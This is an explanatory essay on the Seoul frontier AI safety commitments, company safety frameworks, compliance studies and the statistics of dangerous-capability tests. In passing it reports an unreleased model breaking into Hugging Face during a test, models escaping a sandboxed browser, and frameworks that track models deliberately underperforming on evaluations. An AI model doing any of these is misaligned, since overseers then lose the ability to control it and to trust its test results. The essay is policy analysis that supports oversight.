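# Making the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments Legally Binding

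## What did AI companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the summit, six months after the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England, and announced the commitments together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do then. Each also promised to hold back a model if it could not reduce such a risk to a tolerable level.

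The promises apply to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The commitments respond to a concern that a model good enough to help a biologist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid.

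The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no update after that date. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American and three are Chinese. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer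 of early 2025, is not on the list.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The last four companies signed three days before it opened. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea of such frameworks was less than a year old when the companies signed. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting it. The Center's testing team, ARC Evals, now operates independently as METR. Anthropic (2023) wrote the first framework from a major AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the team's advice, and the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the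 general case for these policies and listed what a good one should contain: limits on capability, protective measures, evaluations, a plan for responding when a model passes a limit, and ways for outsiders to check that the company follows its policy.

Nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and a company that waits to measure the harm will be too late to prevent it. Developers therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how a company defines in advance the capabilities that it presumes to be too dangerous without further protection. The company then commits to add that protection when a model reaches them or, if the protection falls short, to stop scaling up and deploying.

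METR's 2023 example was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need to ensure that no user could get such help and that no one could steal the weights and run the model without restrictions. If the developer could not prevent users from getting this help, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. Security matters even before release because a powerful model can already be dangerous then.

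The commitments depend on finding out in time what a model can do. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some are question sets or simulated tasks with a score. Others are uplift trials, in which testers measure how much better novices perform with the model than without it. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, software tools or extra training, which is called elicitation. Anthropic built this into its first framework, which counted a model as dangerous if it could reach a dangerous capability with additional work costing less than 1 percent of its original training. METR warned at the time that the science was very new and that no one could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

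Anthropic organised its thresholds into "AI safety levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each successive level required stricter security and release conditions, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements. The frameworks that followed vary in form but have most elements in common. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some provision for accountability and for updating the framework. The dangers they covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

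### The eight undertakings

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text. The eight undertakings fall under three "outcomes". In plain words they come to this:

| Outcome | Undertaking | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage the risks | I | Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
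| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable unless reduced, and check how close each model comes |
| | III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights |
| | IV | Lay down what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it |
| | V | Keep improving their ability to do all of the above |
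| 2. Be accountable | VI | Keep to I–V, and assign the staff, roles and resources for it |
| 3. Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how they carry out I–VI, with exceptions, and give trusted parties such as their home governments the detail they withhold |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

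In Undertaking II, a company agrees to set the thresholds that III and IV both refer back to. It must explain how it arrived at them, give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk, and take input from "trusted actors". It may define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone could tell whether a model had crossed them.

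Each company, however, chooses where to set its thresholds. The text does not define "severe", whereas Anthropic had specified in 2023 that it meant catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds for the same danger and both keep the promise. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerned models that help a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold was higher because it concerned help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it. Meta looked at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so its answer depended partly on what other tools were already available. The law firm Freshfields reported that on the summit's last day 27 nations and the European Union set themselves the aim of developing shared thresholds before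 the French summit, but they did so in a separate ministerial statement that placed no duty on the companies.

The companies make their strongest promise in Undertaking IV, where they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds. Because this covers development as well as deployment, a company could have to abandon a model during training, after spending heavily on it. The Seoul text makes no exception for pressure from competitors. METR had suggested in 2023 that a framework might let a company continue in some circumstances if reckless competitors were pressing ahead, provided that it openly admitted its own scaling was no longer safe.

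But the company judges every condition in that sentence for itself. It sets the threshold, runs the tests and selects the safeguards. Under undertaking IV, companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The duty to hold a model back arises when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, and a developer can nearly always argue that more work would be enough. A breach would be clear only if a company recorded that a model was above the threshold and that nothing could fix it, then went ahead anyway.

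Other commitments are worded more loosely. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying the assessment of risk before and during training, the use of evaluation results from inside and outside the company, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments. A company that tests a model only just before release and shows its thresholds to no government can say that it did everything it considered appropriate. Under commitment VIII, a company with no outside involvement can comply by saying so. "Deploy" is also undefined, so it is unclear whether use of a model by a company's own staff counts.

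The phrase "may evolve" in the opening paragraph lets companies change their approaches to all eight undertakings, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. A fair argument for this is that nobody in 2024 knew how to write thresholds that would still make sense two years later. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But the phrase also lets a company loosen a threshold as its models approach it, and nothing in the text distinguishes correcting a commitment from weakening it. METR's guidance had been stricter, and called for protection against rushed or opaque changes.

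### One framework in use: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the five steps of a framework (risk, threshold, evaluation, safeguard, decision). The risk in this case, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was severe harm from cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways this could happen: criminals or hostile states could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that no one had authorised.

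OpenAI has two thresholds for this risk. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

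OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. While solving it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first.

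OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitors are meant to catch what Astra fails to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors may also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the additional computing needed for new monitoring at roughly 20 percent.

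OpenAI decided to release Astra after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though it at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. The model therefore reached the public within weeks of crossing the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. On OpenAI's account, this was consistent with both the framework and undertaking IV because the safeguards were enough. The process led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and narrow what most customers could do with it. But OpenAI attached no figure to "sufficiently" and made the final judgment itself.

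The case also shows how the method can fail at its first step. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The Seoul commitments allow this if OpenAI explains the changes publicly.

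### What "voluntary" means in law

A company that breaks a statute may face investigation by a regulator, a penalty, or a lawsuit from someone the statute protects. The Seoul text appoints no regulator, sets no fine, and gives no government, customer or member of the public a right to sue if a company misses a deadline or releases a model that exceeds the company's own threshold. The companies made their promises to the world at large, not under an ordinary contract in which each side gives something and can hold the other to the bargain.

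Consumer law can apply to such a promise indirectly. In the United States, for example, federal law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, so a company that falsely tells customers it follows its framework may be breaking the law. But because the offence would be the false statement, consumer law does little to prevent a company from openly dropping a safeguard, which is the kind of change that "may evolve" permits.

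The British government did not say in Seoul when it would seek mandatory commitments. At Bletchley, four leading developers had voluntarily agreed to open their models to testing before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly raised this with the responsible ministry and asked when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

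Some supporters of voluntary commitments expected law to follow. METR had written in 2023 that such commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. In the British government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, which signed the commitments, said they helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

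## Have the companies kept their promises?

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Judging whether the framework is specific enough to commit the company to anything takes an expert, and finding out whether the company follows it takes access that outsiders mostly lack. There is therefore good evidence about publication, fair evidence about specificity and little evidence about compliance.

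### Publication

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline. Ten came from the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia and Magic, which signed days before the Paris summit, published the other two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so most appeared close to the deadline. Having a deadline seems to have prompted these companies to publish, but METR still counted twelve frameworks in December.

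METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing rules for AI but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on devices. Counting IBM and Samsung, but not 01.AI and MiniMax, which signed later, six of the original sixteen signatories missed their most easily checked promise, to publish a framework for severe risks.

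A later and smaller check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), rates nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (listed under its newer name, Z.ai) still had none almost sixteen months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, also had none.

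### How specific the frameworks are

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has done the closest reading of the twelve frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and who in the company handles decisions and oversight. A company earns 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, 50 percent for a moderate one, and 100 percent only for an exemplary one. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed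 all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Low scores were likely because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and the researchers call it aspirational. They also offer a fairer comparison, based on the best score any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these leading practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would earn 75 percent and the median company earned 20.

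Several of the weak points concern promises the companies made in Seoul. In undertaking II they agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, yet all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In undertaking IV they agreed to set out what they would do if a risk reached a threshold. Most of the frameworks qualify major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. In undertaking VI they agreed to assign roles, but only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

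Some companies described the dangers more concretely. Meta set out the scenarios it worries about, such as a model that compromises a well-defended corporate network end to end without human help, and listed the capabilities that would make each one possible. OpenAI divided the danger of autonomous models into parts it could track separately, including a model's ability to copy itself and to deliberately underperform in tests. But no company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. Cohere left out self-replication and other autonomy risks because it considered the research on them still immature.

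The study acknowledges that its scores have limits. A company could earn credit for stating a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. And because Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, their ranking differs from others. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while AI Lab Watch, a project that rates a wider range of company practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

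### Whether companies do what they wrote

The most detailed evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an earlier set of commitments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments. Both sets include promises to test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and let outsiders report flaws.

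*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The team looked for public evidence from each company, up to the end of 2024, that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

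Companies did best where compliance was easy or helped them sell. All sixteen reported what their models could do. The average score for watermarking and other ways to mark AI-generated content was 92 percent, although half the companies earned those points only because they made no models for images or sound. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored more than 67 percent. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure fits those scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

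A company can score zero in this study without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without saying how, and full disclosure could help a thief. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their protections publicly. The scores also don't measure how far the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because a company earned the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such promises, companies report what they have done about each one. The Seoul text sets no such deadline for reporting on conduct.

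The Future of Life Institute's index is the best single source on more recent practice. Seven outside experts graded the nine developers from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Only Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, whose release Cumming (2025) announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

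The Institute is an advocate as well as a grader. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Its complaint may be fair for some of the indicators, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and has not done so.

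The table compares the three sets of ratings for every Seoul signatory that appears in at least one of them. A dash means the raters did not cover the company.

| Company | White House promises, public evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of the framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
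| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| IBM | 53% | no framework | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Inflection AI | 37% | no framework | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | no framework | D- |
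| Mistral AI | – | no framework | F |

The Institute's findings on testing are the most relevant to Seoul because the experts graded that area on what companies had done, not on what they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had documented tests for dangerous capabilities, attempted elicitation and used outside testers. None of the nine developers had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations, and some developers paid the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their testing only "after some period of broad internal use". Undertaking I requires an assessment before deployment, but the Seoul text leaves open whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the undertaking.

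The Institute also recorded how much of its framework each company had put into practice. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their policies and safeguards into effect. The index describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The Institute relied largely on the companies' own accounts, which it says it cannot verify.

xAI provides the plainest case of a company not doing what it wrote. It had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final version in August, it had removed those thresholds. A draft binds nobody, and xAI may have had good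 reasons to think the numbers were wrong. But the sequence is the one that the "may evolve" wording in the Seoul text leaves room for, in which a threshold disappears once a model has passed it.

### How companies changed their own terms

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The important change came that February, when version 3.0 replaced binding commitments, including the original pledge to pause, with "recommendations for industry-wide safety". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. Anthropic would now consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on what competitors do.

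The reason for such a condition is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful competitors can still build the same capabilities, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. METR had allowed for such an exception in 2023. The argument is serious, since one company's pause does not remove the danger from its rivals. But under it, every developer may continue as long as any other does, so companies that all reason this way will never stop.

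In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. This does not fit undertaking IV, which is a promise to pause, with no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that the "may evolve" wording covers the change. That argument works for a new way of carrying out the undertaking, such as a better test or a different threshold, but it works less well for a change that removes the duty to stop, which is the substance of the undertaking.

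OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires for models that reach a risk threshold if a rival releases a high-risk model. The thresholds themselves stay the same. Whether this is compatible with undertaking IV depends on what the threshold measures. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals as much help with cyberattacks as OpenAI's model would. OpenAI's model would then add little to the total danger, so a company that defines its threshold by added risk could relax its safeguards and stay below it. If the threshold measures what the model itself can do, as OpenAI's High and Critical levels do, the rival's release doesn't change OpenAI's model, and weaker safeguards leave more of its risk in place. The Seoul text lets a company choose either kind of threshold.

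Clauses like this can also lead one developer after another to relax its requirements. If one releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its requirements in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards collectively. The experts on the Institute's panel made the same complaint in mid-2026 about all the developers with frameworks.

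According to the Institute, Google DeepMind has also in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. METR found in December 2025 that eight of twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development. That was before Anthropic's revision, so the count probably overstates how many companies would now bind themselves to stop.

The same revisions strengthened other parts of the frameworks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment to the risks it covers. Meta described its threats in more detail and said it would assess the catastrophic risk from its staff's use of its models. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether the company has followed its own procedures, and the Institute's experts still judged it the most detailed framework. But the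 companies also loosened their promises to stop when they find a danger, so a law that obliges a company to follow its own framework would enforce the revised text, including the weaker promise.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. As the Institute describes their conditions, a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a pause. Undertaking IV, by contrast, requires each company to stop based on its own findings, whatever the others do.

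### Models that companies held back in 2026

The companies have shown more restraint than these revisions suggest. In early April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, then its most powerful model, to only a handful of trusted organisations because, according to NDTV, it could expose security flaws that attackers could use. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance. Some of its runs cost less than $50. Anthropic did not offer the public a model of this kind until June, when it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

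Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos about two months after dropping its unilateral pledge to pause, so the pledge cannot have been the reason. Other parts of its framework may have played a role, since the framework still ties safeguards to levels of risk. But a company that had built a cheap way to break into most of the world's computers had strong reasons to be careful even without a written policy. The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to delay a valuable product, but not that it did so because of the framework.

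OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra in August 2026 is more clearly linked to a framework. The pause came more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation. Without a threshold that applied before release, no written rule would have required OpenAI to interrupt its own research at that point.

However, this came after an incident in July, when a model whose abilities OpenAI had underestimated broke into Hugging Face. The incident gave the company a reason to distrust its own estimates, and the framework called for stricter safeguards when estimates were higher. The public record does not show how much the incident and the framework each contributed. The order of events still counts against the framework as a safeguard, because under undertaking I the company was supposed to discover such abilities through assessment, before they caused damage outside the company.

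Both companies' actions fell under the milder part of undertaking IV, which has developers hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough. Neither case tested the harder promise to abandon a model for good. The public got Astra within a month of the pause, and a safeguarded successor to Mythos in about two months.

The US government intervened more abruptly. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department cited national security and used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend the model. NDTV instead describes the measure as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners that was in place by 12 June and ended on 30 June. The Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic had already decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to release, and the Seoul commitments gave nobody outside the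 company the power to overrule that decision.

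## Can tests for dangerous capabilities carry legal weight?

If a statute on frontier AI had governed the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic or the US government would have had to prove what the model could do, mostly with dangerous capability evaluations. Legislators who want to make the Seoul commitments binding therefore need to know how much these evaluations can prove. If a model breaks into a network during a test, that proves it can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

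### From a threat to a test score

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) shows how a biological evaluation works. It covers two products that use the same model. Fable 5.1 is for the general public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users.

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it. In CB-2, a model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

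Testers cannot safely act out either scenario, so they choose proxy tasks that require some of the same abilities. For CB-1, Anthropic had the model plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' order checks.

Elicitation comes next. A refusal would look like inability, so Anthropic drew several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it decline harmful requests. Anthropic then compared the scores with benchmarks it had set for each task:

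| Proxy task | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning pathogen acquisition (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA fragments that evade screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five criteria for one pathogen |

The final step is to allow for error. The model cleared one benchmark by a hundredth and missed another by a wide margin, and Anthropic concluded that its abilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. In the body of the card, Anthropic explains that nobody can be fully confident either way and that it "conservatively" treats the model as having these capabilities. The summary at the front states without qualification that the model has them. Engineers can ignore the difference because the same safeguards follow either way, but a court could not, because the body describes a presumption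 and the summary states a finding of fact.

Anthropic relied much more on human judgment for CB-2. It ran two automated tests, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both, and on the RNA task it outscored three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who attempted it. Anthropic still decided the model fell short of CB-2, because it regards the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" and its reviewers found serious weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and committed errors that only an expert would catch.

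That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on the opinions of small panels. Two chemistry experts rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case, which is some evidence that a model can replace specialists. Another assessor could give that evidence more weight.

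The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests for cyberattacks in much the same way but sets no pass mark. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its tests of the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026. The threat is an attacker who already has access to a company's network and directs a model to take it over. The proxy is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

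AISI allowed the model 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but that the test did not show how it would do against strong defences.

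### Whether a law needs proof of presence or absence

One full capture of the network proves that the model can capture that network, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may, for example, have used a poor prompt or stopped the model too early.

A finding that a model lacks a capability can quickly become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. AISI warned at the time that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

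The kind of proof a law needs depends on the duty it creates. If a company must report a dangerous capability or add safeguards once it finds one, evidence that the capability exists is enough. Under Undertaking IV of the Seoul commitments, however, a company may go ahead only if the remaining risk is below its threshold, so it has to show either that the capability is absent or that people have no practical way to misuse it. A law that copied this undertaking would therefore depend on evidence of absence, which is the kind that tests are worst at producing.

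### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts are a small sample. If a model succeeds in three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by the exact method, runs from about 7 to 65 percent. True success rates in that range fit the result reasonably well. A model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time would get three or more successes in about one of every 40 such tests, and a model that succeeds 65 percent of the time would get three or fewer about as rarely.

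The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version. Six successes in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time, so the increase is weak evidence by itself. AISI had better grounds for calling the newer version stronger, because that version had also completed Cooling Tower.

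Suppose a statute required special safeguards for any model that could capture this network more than half the time. With ten attempts, only nine or ten successes would show that a model was above that threshold, and only one or none would show that it was below. Any result from two to eight would be inconclusive, and both of AISI's results fall in that range.

A lower threshold makes it easier to prove that a model has a dangerous capability. Three successes in ten attempts would be enough to show that a model's success rate exceeds 5 percent. A low threshold also suits the threat, because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once. But proving that a model lacks the capability then takes far more attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a success rate of p or higher with 95 percent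 confidence, testers need enough consecutive failures to push that chance below 5 percent.

| Success rate to rule out | Straight failures needed | Tokens at 100 million per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 billion |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 billion |
| 5% | 59 | 5.9 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 29.9 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299.5 billion |

A single success would prevent the series from showing that a model is below the 1 percent limit, even if the model is safely below it. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent, for example, would succeed at least once in 299 attempts about 78 percent of the time. The company could then run a longer series to make its case, at further cost.

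Some developers use a more sensitive rule than averaging results across trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a simulated attack as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. This rule catches many abilities that appear only occasionally, but a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would still fail all 16 trials, and therefore the test, about 85 percent of the time.

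A statute that sets a numerical threshold therefore has to specify the number of test attempts, the confidence level, and who bears the burden of proof when the confidence interval includes the threshold. If the regulator must prove that a model is above the threshold, the company has a reason to run few tests, because uncertainty works in its favor. Requiring the company to prove that its model is below the threshold gives it a reason to run many, but it may never be able to run enough to prove this for a rare and catastrophic capability.

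### Errors that more attempts do not remove

Even 299 failed attempts would give a regulator evidence about only one simulated network, with one set of tools and one token budget. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for errors in the test's design, which can be much larger.

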